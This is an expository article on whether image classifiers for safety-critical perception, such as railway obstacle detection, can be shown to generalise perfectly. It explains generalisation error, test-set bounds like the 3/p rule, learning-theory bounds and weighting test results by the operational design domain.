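# Perfect generalisation in image classifiers: what each kind of evidence can show for safety-critical perception

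## What "perfect generalisation" means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers use classifiers to read traffic signs, sort medical scans and find obstacles in front of vehicles. Anyone who wants to use a classifier's output to control a train or a car has to argue that the result is safe. That argument sometimes assumes that because the classifier was right on its training images, it will be right on every image it could receive. This is the assumption of perfect generalisation. It is a strong assumption, but how strong depends on what "every image" covers and what makes an answer right, and both are hard to define.

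### A camera, a track and a network

Railway obstacle detection is a useful example because the task is narrow. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) covers freight trains that run with no staff aboard, at up to 120 km/h, on ordinary open track. Cameras feed a detection module, which reports either "obstacle" or "no obstacle" to the train's control system. The top hazard in the analysis is a false negative, where the system reports no obstacle although one is present, whereas a false alarm only stops the train.

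The program that interprets the images is typically a convolutional neural network. It receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value for each colour at each pixel. The first layer slides filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights, across the grid. At every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds up the products. A high sum might mark a vertical edge. Further layers do the same to the sums from the layer before. The last layer produces one score per class, and the program outputs the class with the highest score.

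To train a classifier, developers collect images labelled with the correct answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps so that its outputs match more of those answers. Even a small network for handwritten digits has over 60,000 adjustable numbers, according to Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. When a trained network mistakes a cat for a dog, a developer cannot find and repair the line of code responsible, as Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. Developers can, however, run the network on a test set, a collection of images kept out of training, and report the share of correct outputs as its accuracy.

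"Correct" here means agreement with the ground truth, the answer that counts as right for a given image. People usually supply it. For example, *RailGoerl24* (2025), which presents an image dataset from a rail test centre in Görlitz, acknowledges its amateur actors and the people who corrected the annotations by hand.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and objects, in which the system is meant to work. Wiesbrock's ODD for a train centres on the clearance gauge (the zone close to the rails) and also covers the types of line, the signals, the roads that cross the track and the weather. The operational distribution is the probability of each input in real use. An ODD may include both an empty track at noon and a fallen tree in sleet, but the train's camera will record the empty track far more often.

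### The assumption in its original wording

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) named the assumption and stated it exactly. They worked with a network from Audi that uses a camera image to compute the next point a car should steer towards, and they wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left". Nobody can express "the road bends strongly to the right" as a condition on pixel values, so they trained a second network, an "input property characterizer", to output 1 when an image has the property and 0 when it does not, and required it to match the labels on 100% of its training data. Their proof method then uses the second network's output as the definition of a right-hand bend.

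That step depends on Assumption 1, "Perfect Generalization", which states that for every point in the complete input space, the characterizer outputs 1 if and only if the input has the property. Cheng and colleagues distinguish this from "perfect training", which means correctness on every training sample and can be checked by running the training data through the component again. They assume perfect generalisation and do not claim to have a way to check it. The assumption applies only to the small characterizer, not to the network that steers the car. Without it, they need an error rate γ, the probability that an input has the property and the characterizer outputs 0. The proof does not cover such inputs, so the safety claim holds with probability at most 1 − γ.

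("Perfect generalization" also has an unrelated technical meaning in adaptive data analysis, where Cummings, Ligett and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Learning with Robust Generalization Guarantees*, use it for algorithms whose output reveals almost nothing about the training data beyond what access to the underlying distribution would reveal.)

### Four readings of "all inputs"

Taken literally, the complete input space is every array of pixel values that the network can accept. Many classifiers take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Such an image holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and with 8 bits each value can be any whole number from 0 to 255. The number of possible arrays is therefore 256 to the power 150,528, or about 10^362,507. A million trains recording thirty images a second for a century would collect about 10^17 images, and subtracting those from the total would not change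 any digit that anyone would bother to print. (The formula in Cheng and colleagues' paper ranges over all lists of real numbers, which is a larger set still.)

Most of these arrays have no correct label, which is a bigger problem than the size of the set. An array picked at random will look like the static on an old television, and there is no fact about whether static shows an obstacle. Huang and colleagues observe that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense. The standard is the label a human would give the image, and a human would give most arrays no label. Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice. They report in a footnote that a proof attempt starting from the full range of pixel values always turns up counterexamples, but that these are images without texture, far from anything a camera records, and experts reject them.

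A convention could give static a label, for instance by counting any array without a recognisable obstacle as "no obstacle", but the literal reading would still have problems. If static replaced the pixels of a photograph of a person on the track one at a time, the label would have to change at one particular pixel, and no labeller could say which. Developers would also have to make the classifier correctly label an immense number of arrays that will never reach the train.

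A more sensible reading covers every image that a camera could produce. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (Yang and Rinard, 2019) shows how to define such a set without listing it. It starts with a set of states of the world and a description of the imaging process, which maps each state to the images a camera might take of it. The "feasible input space" is the set of all images that at least one of the states can yield. Ground truth comes from the state rather than from someone's judgement of the picture, so an image contains an obstacle if there was one on the track. The paper's example is a toy world in which a camera above an idealised road can only shift sideways and turn. The grey images have 32 by 32 pixels, so about 10^2,466 arrays exist. The feasible images are a tiny fraction of these, because the camera's offset and angle determine which image it takes.

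For a real camera, though, the states of the world include kitchens and coral reefs, where a railway doesn't need its classifier to work. Restricting the states to those the ODD allows gives a third reading, every image within the ODD, which is usually what a safety engineer has in mind. For railways, Gleirscher and colleagues compare the set of images that the network classifies as obstacles with the set of images of real obstacles. The network has no false negatives if the second set lies wholly inside the first. They also note that real obstacles vary infinitely, and that the images of them, though finite in number, are far too many to go through. Another difficulty is that an ODD describes the world in words. It might include "light fog" but exclude "dense fog", and nothing in the pixel values marks the border, so deciding whether an image belongs to the set is itself a perception problem.

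The weakest reading requires correctness on all inputs except a set of probability zero, which allows only errors that will, in effect, never occur. The exception is less useful for digital images. There are finitely many possible pixel arrays, so a set of them has probability zero only if every array in it has probability zero. Whether any array does depends on the model of the camera. If the model describes sensor noise with the usual bell curve, whose tails never reach zero, any scene could produce any array with some tiny probability, so the classifier must be correct on every pixel array. A noise model with a hard limit reduces the number of arrays the classifier must get right, but the meaning of "perfect" then depends on where the modeller put the limit.

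Perfect generalisation is still a meaningful idea for some neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) deals with networks whose inputs form a small grid of discrete values and for which formal tables give the right output at every point. A computer can run such a network on every input, compare each output with the table and store a correction wherever the two differ. The gap between tested and untested behaviour is then zero, because no input remains untested. An image classifier has neither a short list of possible inputs nor a table of correct outputs.

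### The generalisation error

Safety engineers mostly work with a quantity that asks how often the classifier is wrong, and leaves aside whether it is ever wrong. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, define the generalisation error as a sum over all inputs x:

G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × p(x)

Here N(x) is the network's output, f(x) is the ground truth, and p(x) is the operational probability of x. The bracket equals 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. An array of static has a p(x) close to zero and adds almost nothing to the sum, so weighting by p(x) avoids most of the trouble with the literal input space.

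Suppose one camera image in a thousand shows an obstacle. A classifier misses 5% of those images and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 images of empty track. Its generalisation error is 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.00015, so its accuracy is about 99.985%. A program that ignores the camera and always outputs "no obstacle" has a generalisation error of 0.001 and an accuracy of 99.9%.

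Zhao and colleagues treat G as the probability of failure on demand, which the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 uses for systems that act only when called on. Their example is a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system. The measure is the probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand, or equivalently the proportion of failures in an endless run of independently selected demands. If each camera image is a demand and each wrong label is a failure, the sum above is that probability. This equivalence gives machine-learning practitioners and safety engineers a shared measure, and much of the work on quantitative safety arguments for neural networks depends on it.

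It depends on what we choose to count. In the railway example, G counts both false alarms and missed obstacles, but only missed obstacles are the hazard. If a demand means an image with an obstacle in it, the classifier above has a probability of failure on demand of 5%, not 0.015%. Successive images of one fallen tree are also hardly independent selections. An error rate in a safety argument is incomplete unless the argument states what counts as a demand.

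### What ambiguous images do to zero error

Zhao and colleagues split the generalisation error into parts, according to where in the development each part arises:

G = (G − best G for this architecture) + (best G for this architecture − best G for any classifier) + best G for any classifier

The first bracket is the estimation error, the difference in error rate between the trained network and the best network with the same layers and connections. More data and better optimisation reduce it. The second bracket is the approximation error, which reflects the limits of the architecture; a network with too few layers may be unable to pick out a thin cable across the rails whatever its weights. The last term is the Bayes error, the error rate of the best conceivable classifier. An ordinary test estimates only the sum of the three. To take invented figures, if a network errs on 1% of inputs, the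 best network of its architecture on 0.6%, and the best conceivable classifier on 0.1%, then the estimation error is 0.4 percentage points, the approximation error 0.5 and the Bayes error 0.1.

Even the best conceivable classifier can make errors when images are ambiguous, and Zhao and colleagues give the example of an image that different people label differently. This doesn't quite fit their formula for G, which assumes a ground truth function with one right label per image. Under that assumption, a classifier that stored the right label for every image would make no errors, so the Bayes error would be zero. To allow for ambiguity, the indicator in the formula has to be replaced with the probability that the true label of x differs from the output. *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) treats this as the more realistic case.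 No method can predict the label with certainty unless the label's probability, given the image, is always 0 or 1.

Suppose a camera records a dark shape on the rails at dusk, several hundred metres away, and that among all occasions on which it records exactly this image, the shape is a person in 30% and a shadow in 70%. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate, outputs the more probable label, as *Learning of deep convolutional network image classifiers via stochastic gradient descent* (2024) sets out for the two-class case. Here that label is "no obstacle", and it is wrong 30% of the time. If images like this make up one in 10,000, they add 0.00003 to the generalisation error of even the best classifier. Training cannot remove this error, though a sharper lens or a second sensor could, by changing the input. The same limit applies to mathematical guarantees. In *On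 the rate of convergence of image classifiers*, Kohler, Krzyżak and Walter (2020) prove under certain assumptions that the error of convolutional classifiers approaches the optimal misclassification risk, which need not be zero.

The dusk image also shows that the classifier with the smallest G may not be the best one for a railway. A train should brake for a shape that has a 30% chance of being a person, even though classifying such shapes as people raises the error rate.

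Ambiguity is a more serious problem for a claim about every input. Yang and Rinard allow an image to have several possible ground truths, one for each state of the world that could have produced it, and they score the classifier against the worst of them. If even one image within the ODD could have come from either an occupied track or an empty one, any output for that image is wrong in one of the two cases. No classifier can then be correct on every ODD image, even if the Bayes error is far too small to measure. One can stipulate a single right answer, for example the label chosen by a majority of labellers, but a perfect classifier would then agree with the majority even on images where they overlooked somebody.

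This is presumably why Zhao and colleagues set a lower target than Cheng and colleagues do. They take the idea of "possible perfection" from work on conventional software, where an assessor may hold some degree of belief that a program never fails. They apply it only to the estimation and approximation errors, so a network that is perfect in their sense can still be wrong about the shape at dusk.

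### Why 99.9% accuracy is a different kind of claim

Suppose a classifier gets 9,990 of 10,000 test images right. If those images lie within the ODD and their labels are correct, the ten errors refute the claim that the classifier is correct on every ODD image. A score of 10,000 out of 10,000 would not refute that claim, but nearly all the images it covers would still be untested. A high test score therefore does not by itself show that a classifier is correct on nearly all inputs, and perfect generalisation is not the top of the same scale.

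By contrast, a counterexample does not refute the statistical claim, which already allows for some errors. Wiesbrock says that one panda classified as a gibbon does not show that a system is defective, and that a customer may be well satisfied with one error in 10,000. Huang and colleagues are concerned with the other kind of claim. They distinguish risk, which weights errors by how often the images occur, from the safety of an individual decision. They show photographs of cars that an accurate network labels correctly until a slight change turns the output into "bird", "frog", "airplane" or "horse". Such images can be rare enough to leave the accuracy unchanged, but a single one within the ODD is enough to refute a claim of perfect generalisation.

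There is still a good reason to want the stronger claim. If a classifier were correct on every image within the ODD, its generalisation error would be zero under any operational distribution confined to that ODD, and nobody would need to know how often fog or trespassers occur. An accuracy figure holds only for the mix of images used to calculate it. Suppose a classifier is wrong on half of all dusk images and correct on everything else. If dusk images make up 0.2% of the total, its accuracy is 99.9%. If a new timetable then makes dusk images ten times as common, which engineers would call a distribution shift, the same network's accuracy drops to 99%.

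## What a test set can prove about the error rate

A finite test can put an upper limit on a classifier's error rate, but it cannot show that the classifier is right on every image in its operational design domain. If testers draw n images independently from the operational distribution, a classifier with error rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting them all right. For an error rate of 1% and 299 images, that chance is just under 5%, and it is lower still for higher error rates. If the classifier gets all 299 images right, testers can therefore exclude error rates of 1% and above at 95% confidence.

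To find n for any other error rate, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a classifier passes n independent tests without a failure, the result excludes error rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. This approximation comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate p, because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If many teams each tested a classifier with an error rate of exactly p, about one team in twenty would see no failures and wrongly conclude that the rate was lower. The test alone doesn't show that this particular classifier has a 95% chance of having an error rate below p, because that chance also depends on how good the classifier was likely to be before anyone tested it.

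| Error rate to exclude | Tests at 95%, no failures | Tests at 95%, one failure | Tests at 99%, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 4.6 billion |

Medium-sized tests are feasible. Littlewood (2000) reports in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers tested the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor on about 46,000 demands. If none fails, that is enough to show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000 per demand.

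For the obstacle detector, the numbers in the table refer to images that contain an obstacle, because the hazard is a missed obstacle. If one camera image in a thousand shows an obstacle, a team that records at random needs about 30 million images to get the 29,956 with obstacles.

### One failure, and why zero is out of reach

If one test fails, testers must add the probability of exactly one error, np(1 − p)^(n − 1), to the probability of none, and the sum must not exceed 0.05. This raises the number of tests required from 3/p to about 4.7/p. A team that planned 2,995 tests to exclude error rates above 1 in 1,000, and saw one failure, can exclude only rates above roughly 1 in 630.

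A team that sees one failure in its first 2,995 tests can't claim the original limit with 95% confidence just by extending the test to 4,742. Under that procedure, a classifier with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 can pass with either no failures in the first 2,995 tests, or one failure there and none in the next 1,747. The combined probability is 7.6%, above the 5% that 95% confidence allows. The team has to fix the rule for extending the test in advance.

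Developers are likely to respond to a failure by retraining the network. For conventional software, Littlewood advises treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free tests since the last repair, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to a neural network, since retraining can change every weight and so alter the network's output on images unrelated to the one it misclassified.

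No number of tests brings the limit down to zero. A classifier with an error rate p between 0 and 1 always has some chance, (1 − p)^n, of passing n tests without a mistake. If it errs on one image in a billion, it has a 37% chance of passing a billion tests. Ruling out errors requires testing every possible input, which is feasible for the small grids of discrete values in the previous section but not for photographs.

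### A million years on test

Aircraft and railway control systems often have to meet much stricter requirements than 1 in 10,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to verify such requirements by testing. If the permitted failure probability is one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the mean time between failures has to be about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for one failure is then 1.14 million years with one copy of the system running, 114,000 years with ten copies, and 114 years with 10,000.

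Stopping at the first failure also gives a poor test. If testers set the pass mark so that they reject a good system only 5% of the time, then more than half the time they will accept a system that is ten times worse. Waiting for three failures solves this problem but takes 342 years, even with 10,000 copies of the system.

A controller that reads ten inputs a second processes 360,000 in ten hours, so under the same requirement each input may fail with a probability of at most 2.8 × 10^−15. By the 3/p rule, showing that the controller meets this limit takes about 10^15 failure-free inputs.

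Testers can replay stored images to a classifier faster than a camera takes them. Butler and Finelli find that this kind of shortcut can help a great deal when real inputs are rare. A system that gets one input a day, and needs a tenth of a second to test it, would take 1.3 years to test. They add that somebody must also decide whether each answer is correct, which may take longer than producing it. For images, this checking probably takes the most time. A computer that classifies 1,000 images a second gets through 3 billion in five weeks, but labelling them at ten seconds each would take people more than 8 million hours.

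Developers might instead extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they test and repair a program. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the requirement. Finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, the corresponding times were between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

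Littlewood explains that progress slows down because frequent faults show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In IBM's records for nine software products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear once in 5,000 years of use. A team that collects misclassified images and retrains on them should expect a similar slowdown, though neither paper is about neural networks.

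### Correlated frames, wrong labels and repeated use

The 3/p rule requires representative test images, which are a large subject of their own. It also requires that the tests are independent, the labels are right, and nobody has used the test set to choose the classifier. These three conditions are easier to quantify than representativeness.

Video breaks the first. A camera that films a fallen tree for four seconds at 25 frames a second produces 100 images, but if the classifier misses the tree in the first frame it will probably miss it in the second. Score each frame 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose that the scores of any two frames in a clip have correlation ρ, while different clips are independent. For clips of m frames, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent images. Dividing the number of frames by that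 factor gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative about the average. With 100,000 frames in clips of 100 and a correlation of 0.9, this is

100,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.9) ≈ 1,110

Even a correlation of 0.1 between frames in the same clip reduces the effective size of a 100,000-frame test to about 9,200. If the correlation is strong enough to reduce it to about a thousand, the upper limit on the error rate after a test with no failures rises from 0.003% to roughly 0.3%. The formula for effective size applies to averages, so for a test without failures it is safer to count each clip as a single test. A thousand clips without a failure rule out failure on more than about 0.3% of clips, which is almost the same limit. Clips can also depend on one another, for example if a team films all of them on the same line in the same week, and then even a thousand is too high a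 count.

Wrong labels are common in standard test sets. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels are wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That is about 3,000 of the validation set's 50,000 labels.

Some wrong labels make correct classifications look like errors. Suppose 1% of the labels in a test of 29,956 images are wrong and the classifier's true error rate is 1 in 10,000. The test will show about 300 apparent failures, of which about three are real. A team can separate the real failures from the labelling mistakes by rechecking every image where the label and the classifier disagree.

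Other wrong labels hide errors, and they are harder to deal with. If the labellers overlooked a person in dark clothing and the classifier did too, the test counts the answer as correct, and nobody will look at that image again unless the team rechecks all 29,956. This is likely when the same labellers, with the same habits, also labelled the training images. If the labels hide half of the classifier's errors, the team needs twice as many tests to establish the same limit on the error rate. If they hide all errors of one kind, no number of tests will find them.

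Reusing a test set weakens the evidence it provides, because developers select the classifiers that do well on it. A classifier with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing the 299-image test. If a team trains twenty such classifiers whose errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, and the team will present that one. Developers who check the test score after each change and keep the changes that improve it make the same selection gradually, even if they have no intention of cheating. To restore the 95% confidence, they need new test images that played no part in any decision.

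### What learning theory adds

Statistical learning theory offers limits that also cover classifiers that make some errors. The simplest, Hoeffding's inequality, works for a classifier fixed before the test. With 95% confidence, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

√(ln 20 / 2n)

For 50,000 test images, the formula gives 0.0055, or 0.55 percentage points. This does not depend on the number of weights in the network. Because the formula holds for any error rate, it is loose at low ones. If all 50,000 answers were correct, the 3/p rule would give a limit of 0.006%, about ninety times smaller.

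The formula does not hold for the training images, because the training algorithm chose the network for doing well on exactly those images. This is the selection problem again, with far more candidates. If a team chooses among k classifiers using n images, the margin becomes √((ln k + ln 20) / 2n). For a thousand candidates and 50,000 images, that is still only one percentage point. A large image network, however, may have 304 million weights of 32 bits each, and training can in principle end at any combination of their values, so every combination counts as a candidate. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the formula then gives an upper limit of about 5,100%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

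More refined limits on the error rate replace the raw count with a better measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. One such measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. The limit is useful if the VC dimension is much smaller than the number of training images. For large networks the VC dimension is usually larger than that number, so the limit exceeds 100% too.

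For a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the analyst fixes a probability distribution over weights, called the prior, before seeing the data. The analyst then describes the result of training as a second distribution around the trained weights. The bound includes a penalty that depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution has moved from the prior. If the divergence is 10,000 units and the network makes no errors on 60,000 training images, the limit on the true error rate is about 15%. Strictly, this limit applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from the second distribution. Many published limits apply to compressed networks, including the 40.9% that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues reached for ImageNet in 2022.

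Two recent papers give upper limits on the error rate of unmodified networks. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the set of all images into 200 cells, count the training images in each cell, and add a margin based on those counts to the training error. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, retrain the network several times, each time leaving out a fifth of the training images. They then add up three quantities, each with its own statistical margin: how often a nearest-neighbour rule, applied to the network's internal representation, mislabels the omitted images; how often that rule disagrees with the retrained network; and how often the retrained network disagrees with the original.

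The table compares their limits with those that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the ordinary test set, assuming the network's developers had not used that set before. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the two CIFAR sets contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Network and images | Measured test error | Limit from test images (Hoeffding) | Published limit |
|---|---|---|---|
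| ResNet-18, MNIST | 0.6% | 1.8% | 2.6% (Göring and colleagues) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 5.5% | 12.4% (Göring and colleagues) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 20.6% | 44.6% (Göring and colleagues) |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 20.3% | 20.9% | 30.0% to 40.1% (Than and Phan) |

The plain test is better in every row, even though Göring and colleagues use the test images, without their labels, to compute the third of their quantities. They get closer on ImageNet, with a limit of 23.1% for a measured error of 20.9%. But that result is for a nearest-neighbour classifier built on the pretrained network DINOv2, and it is a test-set bound because they checked it on about 10,000 held-out labelled images.

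The range for ImageNet comes from three ways of choosing the cells. Than and Phan get 40.1% with cells placed at random in pixel space, 35.4% with cells based on the features of another trained network, and 30.0% with cells fitted to held-out images.

These ImageNet figures have a more serious problem. The margin does not depend on the network. With random cells it is 36.65 percentage points for all thirty networks in the paper, and the theorem allows the network to depend on the training images in any way. A program could therefore store the 1.28 million training images with their labels and output a wrong class for everything else. Its training error would be zero, so by the formula its true error should be at most 36.65%, but it would be close to 100%. The theorem therefore cannot hold as generally as the paper states it, and the percentages are not guarantees until someone supplies the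 missing condition.

Göring and colleagues built something close to this imaginary program. They trained networks to read house numbers while penalising them for representing images of the same digit in similar ways. Accuracy on the training images stayed near 100%, while accuracy on new images fell towards 10%, the rate expected from guessing.

### Feeding a bound into a hazard rate

Safety engineers already use the failure probabilities of hardware parts to calculate the rate of a dangerous event, which they compare with a tolerable hazard rate. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes treating a trained classifier in the same way. Developers would train it, measure its errors in controlled experiments, and compute a generalisation bound. If the bound was too high, they would add training data and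 start again. Otherwise they would use the bound in the hazard analysis of the whole system.

Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and the tolerable rate of missed obstacles is one in 10 million hours. The system may then miss at most one obstacle in 10,000. A test on 29,956 independent obstacle encounters without a miss would support that limit at 95% confidence. A bound of 30%, even if it applied to missed obstacles, would be 3,000 times too high.

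Kaindl and Kramer knew about this gap. They call their proposal a vision and write that the bounds available at the time were still off by orders of magnitude. The bounds have improved since then, but far too little to matter here. The hazard analysis can still use a limit on the error rate from held-out tests, as they propose, which is sensible and needs no theory of deep learning.

Three difficulties would remain even with much tighter bounds. The usual bounds cover all classification errors together, whereas the hazard analysis needs the rate of missed obstacles. A hazard analysis also takes one number per component, but the procedure that produces a bound has a 5% chance of setting it too low, and it isn't obvious how to account for that chance when the target is one in 10 million. Finally, Kaindl and Kramer want developers to add rare and difficult cases to the training data, but concede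 that this may break the assumption that training and test images come from the same distribution. Göring and colleagues warn that their much newer bounds do not certify that a system is safe to deploy.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

All these bounds assume that past and future images come from the same distribution. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) argues that no finite record of data can establish such an assumption, so a proof can only take it as an axiom. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning covers the case where we assume even less.

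Suppose each image in a finite set is labelled either "obstacle" or "no obstacle". The training images and their labels are fixed, but the other images can be labelled in any way. Under the theorem, every learning algorithm is wrong on exactly half of the unseen images, averaged over all possible labellings of those images. The proof pairs each labelling with the one that differs only on a given unseen image. The training data are the same for both, so the algorithm gives the same answer, which is right under one labelling and wrong under the other. The average error on each unseen image is therefore one half.

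Success on the training images therefore does not by itself justify any claim about other images. Such a claim also needs an assumption about the world, for example that a small change in brightness rarely turns an image of a person into an image of an empty track. The network's architecture and training method build in assumptions of this kind, which developers can't check on the training images alone.

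The theorem gives equal weight to all labellings, and nearly all of them are random noise in which two almost identical photographs of a tree have unrelated labels. Real photographs are not labelled like that, so the theorem does not imply that classifiers must do badly on them. It does not rule out perfect generalisation either, since every algorithm gets some labellings entirely right. The theorem also does not undermine the 3/p rule, because if labels were random, the classifier would fail on about half of the test images and the testers would notice.

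### Low average error and exact learning

Perfect generalisation is a claim about the worst case, but a test set measures an average. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that these correspond to different kinds of learning goal, and that researchers are pursuing the wrong one for some tasks. Statistical learning minimises the expected loss under a distribution. Exact learning, a term they take from Dana Angluin's work of the 1980s, minimises the largest loss on any single input, which amounts to doing well under every possible distribution at once.

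In one of their examples, a program receives pairs of 50-digit binary numbers and must learn from examples which of two rules applies, that the first number is larger than the second or that it is at least as large. The rules give different answers only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10^15 random pairs. A program that learns the wrong rule has an average error far too low for a test to detect, but it is wrong every time the numbers are equal.

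György and colleagues also prove a general version. Suppose two possible labellings differ only on inputs that occur with probability q. Any learner given fewer than 1/(2q) random examples has at least a 25% chance of failing to identify at least one of the two labellings. If two ways of labelling track images differ only on one image in 10 million, say those with a particular kind of trailer on the rails, 5 million training images are not enough to learn reliably which one is correct. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need 30 million images to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such trailer.

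One objection to making exactness the goal is that existing methods keep improving and may remove all the mistakes that matter in practice. Researchers who favour this goal reply that even unlikely mistakes are unacceptable when the result could be catastrophic. Another objection is that nobody can verify exactness in a large network, since checking even the comparison of two numbers might mean running every pair. These researchers accept that verification is hard, but they think the goal is worth having and point to formal verification as a possible way forward.

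Later work shows that exact learning is possible in some cases. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small networks to do arithmetic by showing them each step of the written method. From 25 examples of binary addition with at most three digits, a network learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits, the largest they tried. They extracted a table of discrete rules from such networks and proved that the table adds numbers of any length correctly. Their proof for the trained networks themselves needs additional assumptions, which they support with experiments. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) pursues the same goal for tasks such as searching a graph.

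The proof matters because random tests have missed errors in arithmetic before. Papazov and colleagues describe the Neural GPU, an earlier system that could add random binary numbers a hundred times longer than its training examples. Later checks showed that it failed on sums with long chains of carries, which hardly ever occur in random numbers.

György and colleagues give image recognition as an example of a task where generalising to all new data is impossible, because only data define the right answer, so they do not ask for exactness there. Their argument about averages still applies to an obstacle detector, but their remedy doesn't. Papazov and colleagues could prove their result because they could compare the extracted rules with the definition of addition, and image classification has no such definition. Railways also have different requirements from arithmetic. György and colleagues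 think exactness has the advantage that designers would no longer have to decide which failures are acceptable, but railway engineers already make that decision whenever they set a tolerable hazard rate.

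## Whether test images represent and cover the operating domain

The 3/p rule gives a valid upper limit on the error rate only if testers draw their images in the same proportions as real use does. In practice, they film on the lines they have access to or take images from an existing collection, so the mix is different. In his September 2026 report, Wiesbrock shows how much the mix matters, using a classifier that tells cats from dogs. It correctly classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer has promised a customer in Germany an accuracy of 90%. The customer hires two experienced testers, who each choose 1,000 pictures.

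| Sample | Dogs | Cats | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Same proportions as in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the classifier and the second would reject it, although both calculated correctly. The last row assumes that Germany has three dogs for every four cats.

Either tester could still work out the German figure. Write φ for the share of a class of images in real use, and μ for the classifier's failure rate on that class. Then

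overall failure rate = Σ φ × μ

Here the re-weighted error rate is 4/7 × 5% + 3/7 × 15% = 9.3%, so the accuracy is 90.7%. The correction makes the first tester's estimate less precise. Only 100 of the pictures show dogs, so the re-weighted accuracy has a standard error (its typical random error) of 1.6 percentage points, against 0.9 for a sample of the same size in the right proportions. A test set therefore doesn't have to be representative, as long as the testers know the true proportions and have enough images of every class.

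### A probability for every class of situation

For cats and dogs, the testers have to look up only one ratio. A railway's operational design domain (ODD) has far more kinds of situation, which Wiesbrock's method organises into classes. The modeller first writes an ontology, a formal list of the things that can occur in the ODD, with their properties and relations. A signal, for example, has a type, a state and a position beside the track. The modeller then divides continuous properties into ranges, such as those for track curvature, which run from "very curved" to "almost straight". Choosing one value or range for every property defines a class, and each situation in the ODD belongs to exactly one class.

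Next, every class needs an occurrence probability. Wiesbrock calls an ontology with these probabilities a probabilistically extended ontology. Nobody could fill in the probabilities one by one, so the modeller specifies how often each value occurs on its own and describes the dependencies separately. Suppose half of all days are warm and it snows on 10% of days. If temperature and snow were independent, 5% of days would be warm and snowy. The modeller adds the rule that it does not snow in warm weather. An algorithm then shifts the probabilities until 10% of days are cold with snow, 40% cold without snow and 50% warm without snow, which leaves the original totals unchanged. For looser relations, such as high-speed lines tending to have gentle curves, the modeller writes down a function and a noise level, and the algorithm looks for a joint distribution that fits the function and the totals.

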